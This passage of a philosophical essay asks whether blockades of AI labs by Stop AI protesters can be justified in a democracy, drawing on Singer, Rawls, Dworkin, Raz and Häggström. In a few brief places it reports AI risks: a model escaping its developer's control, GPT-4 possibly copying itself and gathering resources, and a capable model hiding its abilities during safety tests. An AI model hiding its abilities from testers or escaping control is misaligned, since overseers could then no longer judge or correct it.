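California comes closer to the case of the failed ban. In August 2024, its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to have safety plans and a way to shut the models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, about three weeks before the date Stop AI had announced for a blockade at OpenAI. Newsom was elected, but SB 1047 was not a ban on superintelligence, and most legislators had voted for it. The veto is therefore little evidence of whether Californians would allow companies to build a system that nobody could control.

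A year later, Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, including a model escaping its developer's control, and to report serious safety incidents to the state. The legislators had clearly considered the danger and chose to make the labs explain their precautions while the work continued. The protesters who blocked Anthropic's doors in November 2026 therefore had a weaker argument from silence than Kaufmyn had in February 2025, when California had no such law. The White House has proposed that federal law override state AI laws, but Congress had not enacted the proposal when AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026) recorded it in July.

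The European Union has gone further than either. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. Separate duties cover high-risk uses of AI, such as choosing whom to hire. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed those duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The delay shows that European legislators were willing to give companies more time, but it has little bearing on superintelligence, which the Act does not ban either.

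### What activists can still do within the law

Marta would have a better excuse for the padlock if she had no way to call a meeting. AI activists have several comparable options, and one is a bill that puts almost exactly their question to Congress. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed to ban superintelligence permanently and to pause the most advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Some violations would carry up to 20 years in prison. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, wrote that the bill faced "long odds" in a Republican Congress. It will lapse in January unless Congress passes it first, but Democrats won control of Congress in November, and the sponsors can introduce it again.

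Activists can also go to court. On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco, asking a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models. Swenson (2026) reports in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* that the nonprofits argue the companies are breaking California's unfair competition law by endangering public health and interfering with other people's property, such as computer systems. The nonprofits also say the danger has forced them to divert money and staff from other work. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists recursive self-improvement and the development of superintelligence among the practices the complaint calls unlawful. A week later, protesters blockaded Anthropic's doorway by sitting in it to demand a ban on recursive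 self-improvement, which was part of what the nonprofits had asked the judge to order.

The suit complicates the answer from property law. California's offenses of interfering with a business, and of trespassing in order to do so, protect only a "lawful business". If the nonprofits are right, some of what the labs do is unlawful, and legislators have not been silent about it. No court had ruled on the claim when the suit was filed, and the nonprofits may well lose. Even if they win, the judge will order the labs to stop, which won't entitle anyone else to obstruct them.

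Californians can also make laws themselves. Activists can put a ban on the state ballot by collecting signatures equal to 5% of the votes cast in the last election for governor. That would at least end the argument about whether the public had voted on the issue. The next regular opportunity is in November 2028. Kaufmyn, who spoke in 2025 of a risk of extinction within one to three years, might reasonably find that too late. In the meantime, activists can bargain with candidates, publish what they know about the labs, and protest with a bullhorn on the sidewalk outside OpenAI.

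None of these routes is sure to work, and activists could go on trying them forever. Rawls thought that civil disobedience should be a last resort, but that people could stop repeating lawful appeals once the majority had shown itself immovable or apathetic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it is hard to tell when this has happened. It would be easier to tell with AI if legislators had ignored the subject for ten years. In late 2026, with a new Congress about to meet and a lawsuit just begun, activists can claim that the lawful routes are too slow, but not that they have exhausted them.

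They can also claim that the labs have too much influence over those routes. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict state AI laws, announced in August 2025 that it had more than $100 million. One of its backers was Greg Brockman, who later signed the Accord for OpenAI. This is some evidence that the procedure is unfair, as the penthouse owner's dinners were, but the money hasn't all gone to one side. Anthropic gave $20 million in 2026 to a group that supports AI regulation, and the Democrats who won in November stress the need for rules. Secrecy may be a more serious problem than money, because voters can at least try to defeat a candidate whose advertisements the industry paid for, but they can't judge a government review if they aren't allowed to read its terms. Officials had kept confidential the voluntary framework under which the federal government reviews frontier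 models, and the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump to publish it.

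## Does extinction risk lie outside what a majority may decide?

Suppose Congress did pass a law expressly allowing companies to build smarter-than-human systems. An activist could accept that the vote was fair and still deny that it bound her, on the ground that no majority has the authority to risk everyone's life. She would be claiming that her duty to obey never covered this law, just as the promise to a friend never covered a burglary. That is different from claiming that the stakes outweigh her duty, as the injured cyclist outweighed the promise.

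Christiano says that some considerations merely compete with democratic authority, while others undercut it. A legislature might, for example, forbid one citizen who has done nothing wrong to vote in an election or two. If this law had real weight because a democratic assembly passed it, the loss of a couple of votes by one person could hardly outweigh it. Yet the law seems to have no claim on anybody, so Christiano concludes that it never had any authority. Viehoff calls such cases "authority gaps".

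An activist who appeals to the risk of extinction has to show that chaining the door does enough good to justify breaking the law. If Congress had no authority to permit superintelligence, she can answer the charge of defying its decision without showing that the blockade does any good. But she would still have broken trespass law. As Ten (2011) explains in *The Limits of Democratic Authority*, a legislature that exceeds its authority in Christiano's theory usually loses it only over the offending law, so trespass law would still bind her even if the law on AI were void.

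### The limits that the three arguments set

Singer's argument itself implies some limits. Ruth gives up the last word on the newspaper in return for an equal say, so the other students can't expect her to accept the results if they take away her vote or forbid her to argue before the next meeting. A permanent minority, like Catholics in Northern Ireland, gets much less in return for accepting defeat than the majority does.

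Singer is reluctant to add to these limits. In a passage from *Democracy and Disobedience* that Bedau (1991) reprints in *Civil Disobedience in Focus*, he doubts that it helps to specify, in terms of rights or justice, what a majority may legitimately do. People who all believe in religious freedom disagree about whether it protects a group that takes LSD as a sacrament. He accepts that majorities sometimes deliberately exploit a minority, but doesn't think most disputes that lead to disobedience are like that.

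A law allowing risky AI development would not take away anyone's vote or silence anyone. People who vote for superintelligence will die with everyone else if it goes wrong, so the majority would not be exploiting activists by expecting to collect the benefits while the activists bear the danger.

Waldron makes his case for legislatures only where democratic institutions are in reasonably good working order and most people care about individual and minority rights. Good working order includes votes for all adults, serious debate, careful scrutiny by committees and a willingness to correct unequal representation. He doesn't require perfection, though he calls the way American politicians draw electoral districts "disgraceful". He doesn't require good laws either, so allowing a dangerous technology would not show that a legislature was in bad working order, though allowing it without hearing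 any evidence might.

The second condition, a general commitment to rights, is meant to rule out the tyranny of the majority. Waldron distinguishes the people who lose a vote from the people whose rights the vote is about. He thinks we should worry most when the two groups are the same, as when white legislators outvote Black legislators to protect white privilege. An activist outvoted on extinction risk has not been singled out in this way, because everyone who votes to accept the risk also puts their own life at stake.

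Waldron also considers an example from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, in which terrorists let a captive take part in a majority vote on his fate. The captive has no reason to respect the result. Dworkin infers that majority decisions are legitimate only among people who respect one another's rights. Waldron accepts this if it means that people must take those rights seriously and try in good faith to work out what they are. If it means that they must reach the correct answer, no political system would qualify. By Waldron's standard, Congress would keep its authority if it studied extinction risk carefully and underestimated it, but not if it didn't care whether people died.

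Christiano sets more specific limits. A legislature exceeds its authority if it knowingly violates the core of people's democratic rights or of liberal rights such as freedom of conscience, expression and association. Its authority also weakens if it fails to guarantee everyone an economic minimum, or if a sizable group never or almost never gets its way. For such a group, he suggests partial self-government or strong rights of consultation. Allowing risky AI development would not directly breach any of these limits. If AI later put millions of people out of work and Congress let them go hungry, they would have a complaint under the economic minimum, but not one about extinction.

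Christiano says that a democracy keeps its authority even when it commits major injustices, unless it publicly treats people as unequal. Ten finds this hard to reconcile with Christiano's claim that a democracy must satisfy the interests of persistent minorities above some threshold. Migrants may suffer more than a persistent minority, and so may prisoners whose sentences are excessive because voters believe myths about crime. Ten asks why grave injustices to them shouldn't undercut the legislature's authority as well.

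An AI activist can take Ten's question further, since extinction would put everyone below any threshold. Christiano could answer that nobody is treated as an inferior when everyone shares the danger. But it would be very strange if a law that let a company kill one village had no authority, while a law that let it kill everybody did. Some limit must protect people's lives even when the majority is endangering its own. The activist's difficulty is that allowing a risk of death is different from allowing killing, and democracies allow risks of death all the time.

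### Risking people's lives without their consent

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) compares Sam Altman, deciding whether to release a new model, to a taxi driver who offers to jump the gap in a rising drawbridge. The jump would save five minutes, with a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car, including the passenger's two closest relatives. The passenger says no. A new model might do far more good than saving five minutes, but it might also kill far more people, and nobody has a reliable estimate of the danger. Unlike the driver, who asked his passengers, Altman has asked few or none of the eight billion people whose lives may be at risk.

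Häggström asks for the population's collective consent to AI risk, rather than the consent of every person whose life is at risk. That consent would come through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. In medicine, informed consent gives each patient a veto over her own treatment, but if everyone had a veto over large engineering projects, there would be no more of them. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson points out that anything less than a veto isn't really informed consent, because people can't opt out. In August 2025, Häggström thought that even the collective consent he asks for, and the elections and understanding it requires, did not exist. The Congress elected in November 2026 may be friendlier to AI rules, but people voted for it for many reasons, and hardly any voters can have meant to accept a particular chance of dying.

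This supports the activist's complaint that nobody has asked the voters, but it doesn't show that the voters have no right to decide. If Häggström's elections took place and a well-informed majority chose to go ahead, the companies would have the consent that he says they lack, though he might still think the majority had made a terrible choice.

Traffic law suggests that he is right not to demand everyone's consent. Legislators who raise a speed limit know that more people will die, and they don't ask each pedestrian for permission. But most pedestrians benefit from roads, and each faces only a small risk. Pollution is harder to justify, because people who live beside a refinery may breathe most of the fumes and get little of the profit. They have a stronger complaint of unequal treatment than the AI activist, because the danger she fears also threatens the people who outvoted her.

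Nuclear weapons are the closest parallel. Nobody can opt out of a nuclear war, and the dead would include people in countries without nuclear weapons. Governments also keep these weapons partly because their rivals do, which is one reason AI labs give for racing one another. Many people think nuclear weapons are immoral, but few deny that a democracy has the authority to decide whether to keep them.

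Before the first nuclear test, in July 1945, some of the physicists who built the bomb worried that it might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Three of them judged this very unlikely but added that more work was "highly desirable". The test went ahead. Häggström finds similar language in OpenAI's report on GPT-4, where the company wrote that the model was probably not yet able to copy itself and gather resources on its own, but that the risks needed further research. No electorate approved the test or GPT-4's release, so both are examples of experts acting without a majority, not of a majority exceeding its authority.

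AI differs from traffic partly because the risk can grow to cover everyone. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed the term "Faust parameter" for the highest probability of extinction a person would accept in return for the benefits of AI, and gave his own as 2%. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to one model at a time. If each release carried an independent 2% risk, the chance of surviving 35 releases would be about 49%. A majority that accepted the risk of one release would not have accepted the combined risk of all 35.

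The more important difference is that extinction is final. A driver who thinks the speed limit is too high can still campaign to lower it next year, even after a terrible crash, but if AI kills everyone, nobody will be left to change the law. Goodin (2011) argues in *Democratically Binding* that no electorate may bind later ones, because the reasons for letting one generation govern itself apply equally to the next. He compares this to Mill's argument that respect for people's choices gives no reason to respect a choice to give up all future choices, such as selling oneself into slavery. He adds that a democracy defeats the purpose of having a democracy if it wantonly neglects everyone's interest in life.

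This seems to me the best argument for putting extinction outside a majority's authority, and it doesn't depend on anyone being treated unequally. It also applies if AI systems take control but keep people alive, since people wouldn't be governing themselves then either. A later Congress could still repeal a ban on superintelligence, even one described as permanent.

But a Congress that allowed superintelligence would be accepting a risk of ending democracy, not voting to end it. Going to war with a nuclear power carries that risk too, so if any risk at all put a decision beyond a majority's authority, decisions about war would never bind anyone. If the risk has to be large, somebody must judge how large it is, and people disagree about that. Marta's neighbors believed the inspector who called the boiler probably safe, so she disagreed with them about the facts. If the inspector had told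 them the boiler had a one-in-four chance of exploding, and they had voted to run it anyway to save money, she could fairly have said they had no right to take that vote.

Lab executives have put themselves closer to the second case. Häggström notes that Amodei has estimated the danger at 10 to 25 percent. Most legislators have said nothing like this. If they sincerely think the risk is small, activists disagree with them mainly about the facts, and it is much harder to claim that they have knowingly exceeded their authority.

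### People who would die without a vote

Suppose the boiler could also bring down the building next door. The people who live there weren't invited to the meeting, yet Marta's neighbors voted on those people's lives as well as their own. Warren (2017), in *The All Affected Interests Principle*, describes the basic intuition behind the principle as wanting a say in decisions that significantly affect one's life.

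Goodin's version of the principle would give a vote to everyone who would probably be affected by any possible decision on any possible agenda. He accepts that this leads to a single worldwide electorate voting on everything. The alternative is to treat each community's existing membership as beyond democratic criticism, which would make a country where only one person in a thousand can vote as democratic as one where every adult can. Goodin considers this absurd.

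On Goodin's principle, a vote in Congress to permit superintelligence would leave out most of the people the technology might kill, including American children. Goodin thinks parents can represent their children fairly well, because they know them and want them to flourish, and he mentions proposals to give parents extra votes. The interests of parent and child mostly coincide on extinction, more than they do on public debt, but other voters' interests may differ from children's. A sick man of eighty has few years to lose and might gladly accept some risk of extinction in return for faster medical research, while a healthy ten-year-old could lose seventy years.

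People who haven't been born are harder to represent. If each person has two children, someone alive today will have 1,024 descendants in the tenth generation (Goodin gives the figure as 256). Nobody can feel a parent's concern for all of them, so Goodin suggests a public official, such as a Commissioner for the Future, to speak up when a government neglects its duties to later generations. A majority could overrule the commissioner, but Goodin thinks that majority would be acting undemocratically.

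This argument works better for nuclear waste than for extinction. People living near a leaking dump in 300 years will have interests that today's voters ignored. If AI kills everyone, future generations will never exist, so it is unclear whose interests the voters will have ignored. Häggström avoids this puzzle because he thinks the deaths of people alive now are reason enough to act.

The activist's strongest argument is therefore about foreigners and children. The reply to Singer's argument about the young and the unborn also applies to it, since nearly every law, including the ban that Stop AI wants, affects people who have no vote. Goodin presents the worldwide electorate as an ideal, and says it might even be wrong to pursue it in the present world. Christiano also hopes for a global political community one day, but he thinks it would be deeply unwise to undermine the limited justice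 of existing democracies for a speculative gain.

*Defining the demos* (2012) suggests a way around this reply. It argues that people should ask what a group may permissibly do, not who should take part in the decision. Suppose a village votes unanimously to empty a tank of poison into a river above a small town. Letting the townspeople vote wouldn't solve the problem, since the village might outvote them. The village has no right to poison the town however it votes, so a villager who shuts the valve doesn't override any decision her neighbors were entitled to make.

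Critics of the blockades can reply that an activist has no mandate from the people she says Congress left out. Congress consults hardly anyone in Dhaka about AI, but she doesn't either, and nobody there elected her. Some people there may want AI research to go faster. This is a poor reply to the villager, who needs no mandate to stop a poisoning, because everyone in the example knows that the tank contains poison. If half the townspeople believed that it held fertilizer and wanted it, she would be deciding for them just as her neighbors had tried to. People abroad disagree about AI in much the same way. Waldron makes a related point about courts when he says that a badly working legislature isn't enough to justify giving judges the last word, because the judges may be no better.

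### Must a democracy be good at avoiding disasters?

The first chapter of David Estlund's *Democratic Authority* begins with the old argument against democracy that nobody would settle a life-and-death medical question by vote. Estlund answers that a doctor's right to treat a patient comes mainly from the patient's consent, not the doctor's expertise.

Estlund's *Democratic Authority* (2007) nonetheless defends epistemic proceduralism, the view that a democratic law binds people partly because the procedure behind it tends to produce better decisions than chance would. He compares democracy to a jury. A jailer should respect an honest jury's verdict even if it is mistaken, but nobody would expect him to respect a verdict that the court had reached by tossing a coin.

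To test a procedure this way, people need outcomes they can agree are bad. Estlund suggests great disasters such as war, famine, epidemic, genocide and economic or political collapse. Extinction obviously belongs on the list. One bad decision doesn't show that a procedure has failed, any more than one wrongful conviction discredits juries. The activist would have to show that democracies are generally bad at avoiding disasters, or at least disasters of this kind.

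Democracies have a fairly good record on other disasters. The economist Amartya Sen observed that no functioning democracy with a free press has had a major famine. Christiano cites evidence that democracies with high participation and real competition protect basic rights much better than authoritarian states do. But famines give plenty of warning. Hungry people complain, reporters write about them, and ministers worry about the next election. An AI catastrophe might come without such warning, and there might be no later election in which voters could hold the government responsible.

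Voters also depend on the labs' safety tests for much of what they know. Häggström argues that these tests can't establish that a model is safe, because testers can't try every situation it will meet, and a capable model might hide its abilities during the tests. If he is right, even a diligent legislature would be judging the danger from poor evidence. This is a good reason to doubt that democracies pass Estlund's test on AI, but it is no reason to think they do worse than chance.

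Estlund's test also depends on whether some other procedure, which people with different reasonable views could all accept, would do better. A panel of experts might estimate the risk more accurately, but people would disagree about whom to put on it. Letting anyone who foresees a catastrophe shut down whatever might cause it would be worse. Some people expect a catastrophe if China builds superintelligence first, and they could block the offices of whoever enforced a ban. Giving independent inspectors access to the labs and requiring them to report publicly to Congress before it votes would be more promising. If legislators refused to hear such evidence, the activist could fairly say that their decision deserved little more respect than a coin toss. The bills in Congress and California's SB 53 show that legislators have at least looked at the evidence, though she can still call their response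 inadequate.

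## Can a blockade be an appeal to the majority instead of defiance of it?

An activist can accept that a fair vote binds her and still break the law to ask for another vote. If her sit-in appeals to the majority, it leaves the majority free to decide, so it is hard to say she has overridden anyone. Several philosophers who believe in a duty to obey democratic law accept this kind of disobedience. They disagree about how much disruption it may cause and whether people who dislike the cause must tolerate it.

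### Singer's exceptions

Singer makes an exception for disobedience that publicizes a view which hasn't had a fair hearing. He expects Ruth to accept the vote on the newspaper because she had an equal say, but she wouldn't have had one if the other students had voted before she could speak. In the early 1960s, Bertrand Russell led a campaign in England against nuclear weapons, as Bedau notes, and broke the law to publicize it. AI activists could claim this exception more easily in 2024 than in December 2026, now that a senator has proposed a ban on superintelligence and the president has signed an accord about it.

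Singer also allows disobedience that asks the majority to reconsider. The 18 students who outvoted Ruth may have chosen the newspaper without much thought because they like the crossword, while she can hardly bear to have it in the room. A show of hands doesn't record how much each person cares. Ruth could show how much she cares by hiding the newspaper one morning, telling everyone that she had done it, and accepting a week's ban from the common room. If the 18 find that they don't much mind which newspaper they get, she has helped the room make a better decision. If they buy another copy and vote the same way again, they have shown that they won't reconsider, and Singer says that this sort of disobedience must then stop.

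He thinks some inconvenience is compatible with a fair compromise because it tests how much the majority cares. In theory, he says, weighting votes by strength of feeling would be fairer than counting them equally. But the test works only on people who suffer the inconvenience. A chain on OpenAI's door delays OpenAI's employees but doesn't affect a bus driver in Fresno, so his patience with it doesn't show how strongly he feels about AI.

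Activists can also show how much they care without inconveniencing anyone. Pho (2026) reports in *From hunger strikes to human barricades* that Elliot Callender reached the tenth day of a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters on 2 December 2026. Reichstadter had fasted there for 30 days in 2025. Several outlets covered his fast, but Anthropic did not respond (Morgan, 2026). A hunger strike shows strong feeling at least as well as a night in a cell does, and if the activists are appealing to the public, Anthropic's silence doesn't show that the appeal failed.

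Singer is describing a determined minority that disagrees with an indifferent majority. Stop AI believes that most of the public already agrees with it but doesn't yet care enough. If that is true, the group is asking the majority to insist on its own opinion, which is easier to reconcile with majority rule than asking it to change its mind.

### Rawls and fidelity to law

Rawls compares civil disobedience to public speech. In the part of *A Theory of Justice* that Bedau reprints, he says it may "warn and admonish" but "is not itself a threat". The protester breaks a law but shows what Rawls calls fidelity to law by acting openly, avoiding violence and accepting the legal consequences. Someone who only wanted her own way would have good reason to run, so a protester who waits for the police gives the majority some evidence that she is sincere.

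A protester can accept the consequences without agreeing that she deserves them. Rawls lets her contest the charge in court, so Kaufmyn didn't show bad faith by planning a necessity defense. But an order to stay away from OpenAI is one of the consequences, and anyone who violates it by going back has stopped accepting them. In 2024, Stop AI's organizer openly promised that members would keep returning and accepted jail as a consequence, but treated any milder penalty as if it didn't matter.

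Rawls might object more to the subject of the blockades than to their manner. He would normally reserve civil disobedience for clear violations of equal liberty or fair opportunity, such as denying a minority the vote, because everyone can see them. He would leave most economic disputes to ordinary politics, because opinions about them depend on speculative theories, many statistics, and "shrewd judgment and plain hunch". Most forecasts about superintelligence depend on the same kinds of evidence and guesswork.

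Singer thinks this is too narrow. Rawls's protester appeals to a conception of justice that the majority already holds, and Singer asks why she shouldn't try to change that conception. Rawls believes that cruelty to animals is wrong but that people don't owe animals justice, so on his theory no amount of cruelty could justify civil disobedience. In the same collection, the legal scholar Kent Greenawalt imagines vegetarians who lie down in a stockyard even though they expect it to take generations to convince most people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports the criticism that people may disobey in defense of values other than justice, such as security. These critics seem right, because a warning that everyone may die deserves a hearing whether or not it fits a theory of justice.

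Rawls also worries that too many groups might disobey at once. If AI activists may block doors, so may every group that has waited as long and has an equally good case, and if they all did so together, the disorder might damage the institutions they were appealing to. He suggests that such groups agree to limit the total amount of disobedience. This is a reason for restraint in a city with many blockades. The police handcuffed at least four people at Anthropic in November 2026, so San Francisco is far from that situation.

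### Dworkin and the missile protests

The closest precedent for the AI blockades is probably the campaign against American nuclear missiles in Western Europe in the early 1980s. Protesters feared a war that would kill millions of people, and some sat down in front of military bases. The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin discussed the protesters in a paper he gave in 1983 at a conference of the German Social Democratic Party in Bonn, which he published as "Civil Disobedience and Nuclear Protest" in *A Matter of Principle* (1985).

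Dworkin wanted "a working theory" of civil disobedience that people could apply without first agreeing about missiles. Norman (1986), in *Civil Disobedience and Nuclear Protest*, a reply that borrows Dworkin's title, explains that such a theory considers what kind of conviction the protesters have, and leaves aside whether they are right. A general and a pacifist could then agree that a sit-in was legitimate while disagreeing about everything the protesters said. Dworkin described three kinds of conviction:

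- **Integrity:** the law orders someone to do what her conscience forbids. Before the American Civil War, for example, a Northerner might refuse to hand over a fugitive slave.
- **Justice:** people believe that the majority is oppressing a minority, as the students at segregated lunch counters did.
- **Policy:** people believe that the majority is making a dangerous mistake, which will harm the majority along with everyone else. Dworkin put the missile protests here.

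Someone who acts from integrity often can't wait. If a fugitive comes to her door tonight, she can't lobby Congress before deciding whether to let him in. People who act from justice or policy are trying to change what the government does, so Dworkin expects them to try lawful politics first and to consider whether they will make matters worse.

He also asks how they expect the lawbreaking to work. A persuasive strategy makes the majority listen, in the hope that it will change its mind. A non-persuasive strategy makes a policy so expensive, frightening or inconvenient that the majority gives it up while still believing in it. Suppose protesters block the road to a missile base. Their strategy is persuasive if they hope that a driver stuck in traffic will go home and read about nuclear war, and non-persuasive if they hope that the government will run out of money for police.

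Dworkin finds lawbreaking meant to persuade fairly easy to justify. Majority rule assumes that the majority will listen to arguments against its decisions, so protesters can make it listen without rejecting majority rule. A non-persuasive strategy needs a further excuse. People who believe that the majority is oppressing a minority have one, because on a common view of democracy no majority has a right to do that. Dworkin would let them make an injustice more burdensome for the majority to continue if persuasion is hopeless and they have a reasonable chance of success.

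People who merely think a policy unwise don't have that excuse, because they accept that the majority is entitled to decide what is good for everyone. If they make its policy too burdensome to continue, they replace the majority's judgment of the common interest with their own. Dworkin compared this to blackmail. He concluded that civil disobedience against the missiles was very hard to justify, and he challenged its defenders to show how a working theory could accept it. Norman welcomed Dworkin's aim but rejected his conclusion and tried to meet the challenge.

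Markovits (2005), in *Democratic Disobedience*, accepts that a democratic government probably has the authority to deploy missiles. But he argues that even a well-run democracy sometimes adopts policies that its citizens have never properly engaged with and can't regard as their own, and that disobedience can help to correct this. AI activists complain that the public has never seriously debated superintelligence, so they could use his theory to defend disobedience that starts that debate. It would be much harder to use the theory to defend a blockade that closed a lab for good, because the protesters would then have settled the question before the public had debated it.

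### Does extinction make it a matter of justice?

No law orders the activists to build AI or to work for a company that does, so they don't act from integrity in Dworkin's sense. A fear of extinction looks more like a belief about policy, since voters who allow superintelligence risk their own lives too. The number of deaths doesn't change this, because Dworkin treated the missile protesters' complaint as about policy even though they feared a disaster of nearly the same size.

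An activist could point again to the foreigners and children who have no vote, and add that a few companies hope to make a fortune. Those are complaints about injustice, but opponents of the missiles could have made similar ones. To find out whether she objects to the injustice or to the policy itself, she could imagine that AI endangered only American adults, all of whom could vote on it. If she would still chain the door, she objects to the policy.

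Kaufmyn seems to have had both objections. She spoke to KQED about extinction, but told Morgan that for her the campaign was "really about being anti-establishment, being anti-fascist". Holdo (2026), in *Can AI tolerate a disruptive democracy?*, quotes her saying that technology billionaires are creating "a dystopian fascist surveillance police state". Someone who believes this thinks a powerful few are oppressing everyone else, so on Dworkin's theory she acts from justice even if she is mistaken.

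This makes it too easy to escape Dworkin's objection, because almost any policy treats somebody unjustly in the eyes of its opponents.

The danger of extinction gives activists an excellent reason to make voters pay attention, but a much weaker reason to stop trying to convince them. The students who sat in at segregated lunch counters could say that many white voters benefited from segregation and so had a motive not to listen. Voters gain nothing from a catastrophe that kills them, and most would presumably want to prevent it if they believed it was coming. The labs' owners do have a motive not to listen, but Congress can overrule them.

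### Do protesters have a right to disobey?

Even an activist who only wants to persuade people will meet some who think her cause is absurd. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz argues that they don't have to tolerate her lawbreaking in a liberal state, by which he means one whose laws adequately protect everyone's right to take part in politics.

In the essay that Bedau reprints, Raz distinguishes doing the right thing from having a right to do something. People have a right to express foolish opinions, though they would do better not to. Nobody needs a right to do what is already right. A right to civil disobedience would therefore have to protect people with bad causes as well as good ones. If it covered a blockade of OpenAI, it would also cover a man who chained the doors of a government safety office to speed up AI research.

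Raz then argues that the right to take part in politics has limits, and that the law should set them. If it sets them reasonably, people already have all the political freedom they are entitled to, and that freedom doesn't include breaking the law. A reasonable limit is binding even if legislators could have chosen a slightly better one. In San Francisco, the law set the limit at the edge of the sidewalk.

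Raz thinks civil disobedience in a liberal state may be right if the cause is good. He doesn't insist that it be a last resort, because a long miners' strike, though legal, might do more harm than a march that illegally obstructs a highway. But he thinks protesters can't demand toleration from people who reject their aims. If he is right, Kaufmyn can't justify the blockade to those people by saying that she was sincere, peaceful and open about it. She has to convince them that she was right about AI, or at least that the danger was serious enough to make the blockade worthwhile.

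Lefkowitz (2007), in *On a Moral Right to Civil Disobedience*, argues that protesters do have such a right, and he derives it from the authority of democracy itself. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People need common rules to protect one another's rights, and they disagree about which rules would be best.
2. Each of them is therefore entitled to an equal part in the decision.
3. Debate has to stop at some point so that people can vote, and the losers may have lacked time, money or allies rather than good arguments.
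4. Public disobedience lets them keep pressing their case and makes up for some of this bad luck.

Therefore the right to take part in politics includes a right to limited civil disobedience.

Lefkowitz concludes that citizens of a liberal democracy have a duty either to obey the law or to disobey it publicly. Someone who secretly cheats on their taxes does neither. Kaufmyn disobeyed publicly, so on this view she did her duty, even if she was wrong about AI, provided her protest stayed within suitable limits. Someone who agrees with Lefkowitz can accept that a democracy has authority over its citizens and still reject premise 2 of the democratic objection, which makes obedience the citizens' only option.

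Raz could reply that the law itself should make up for the losers' bad luck, perhaps by opening more public places to demonstrators. This would help, but every debate would still have to end before some people had finished arguing. A chained door also attracts attention partly because chaining it is illegal, and reporters would soon lose interest if the city issued permits for it. Lefkowitz therefore has the stronger argument, at least about short protests. But a right that makes up for bad luck in a debate is a right to be heard again, so it doesn't cover keeping a lab closed until its owners give in.

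Lefkowitz thinks the state may penalize civil disobedients but not punish them, and *In Defense of Penalizing (but not Punishing) Civil Disobedience* defends this view against Brownlee's criticisms. A penalty such as a parking ticket makes a driver pay for blocking the street without suggesting that she is wicked, while a punishment such as a sentence for robbery also condemns the offender. On Lefkowitz's view, San Francisco could cut the chain and make Kaufmyn pay for the trouble. Her conviction is harder to see as only a penalty, because the district attorney called the verdict "a resounding message".

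### When a protest does coerce

Holdo, a political scientist at Lund University, thinks citizens may have a responsibility, as well as a right, to disrupt. He says many people feel that Kaufmyn did what every citizen should be doing, and that she aimed to "sound the alarm". He also draws on the political theorist Clarissa Hayward, who argues that disruption forces people to confront what they have been trying not to know. A blockade could plausibly persuade people in this way. A voter may have heard lab executives talk about human extinction and put it out of her mind until a 69-year-old retired teacher goes to jail over it.

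The philosophers Holdo cites support him less than he suggests. Jürgen Habermas, who wrote about the same missile protests as Dworkin, defended civil disobedience as a symbolic appeal to the majority. Holdo also says that Thomas Hobbes gave subjects a permanent right to revoke their consent to the state, but Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* that subjects can't cast off their sovereign without his permission, although they may resist him to save their own lives. Holdo asks whether citizens should stay docile or do what they can to disrupt, but the protesters in the Kaufmyn case had a third option, to move to the sidewalk and keep shouting.

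In *Cambio climático y desobediencia coercitiva*, García Gibson (2022) accepts that some climate protests coerce people. He rejects attempts to describe all of these protests as democratic, because he thinks they don't always improve public deliberation. But he argues that coercive disobedience can be undemocratic and still permissible, because climate change is such a grave danger to the basic rights of millions of people.

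An AI activist could follow him and defend a long blockade as justified coercion. That would be more honest than calling it an appeal to the majority. But she would lose the kind of defense Dworkin hoped to provide, one that people could accept without first agreeing with her. Climate activists can point to warming that scientists have already measured. The AI activist would have to convince people that systems nobody has built yet will endanger their rights. If she could convince most of them, she would have much less need for coercion.

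Coercion isn't always a breach of duty, since a legal strike can coerce an employer too. The philosopher Vinit Haksar, also in Bedau's collection, quotes Gandhi on the milk drivers of New York. Gandhi thought that drivers who were starving on low wages could stop work after trying every other proper remedy, even if babies died for lack of milk. He said "There is no violence when there is no infraction of duty", and the drivers had no duty to deliver milk in all circumstances. This seems too lenient toward the drivers, but the distinction is useful. OpenAI's engineers could halt the company by resigning together, and they would only be withholding work that they have no permanent duty to do. A blockader, by contrast, stops other people from doing legal work that they want to do.

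### A picket, a chained door and a long blockade

Suppose 40 people protest at a lab with 600 employees. On the first Monday, they stand on the sidewalk with signs, and the employees walk past them. Nobody has broken a law, so the democratic objection doesn't apply. It wouldn't apply even if, instead of trying to persuade the employees, the protesters hoped to make them uncomfortable enough to quit.

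On the second Monday, five of the protesters chain the doors at nine o'clock and sit down. They explain themselves to reporters, and the police cut the chain at 9:45. If nobody could work in the meantime, the lab has lost 450 hours of staff time, which is a nuisance but not enough to change its plans.

The next week, the protesters begin a blockade that they plan to continue until the lab abandons its new model. They return every morning, and volunteers replace anyone in jail. After 30 eight-hour days, the lab has lost up to 144,000 hours of work. Its managers may well give in, even if neither they nor the voters have changed their minds about AI.

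| | Doors chained until police arrive | Entrance blocked until the lab gives in |
|---|---|---|
| Singer | He would allow it as a plea to reconsider, if the protesters stop once the majority refuses. | He would object, because the protesters carry on whatever the majority says. |
| Rawls | The protesters show fidelity to law, though he might find their subject too speculative. | The protest has become a threat, even if they go to jail willingly. |
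| Dworkin | The strategy is persuasive, so it is compatible with majority rule. | The protesters raise the cost of a policy they think unwise, which is the hardest kind of disobedience to defend. |
| Raz | They have no right to do it, but it may be right if their cause is good enough. | The same is true, but they have far more harm to justify. |
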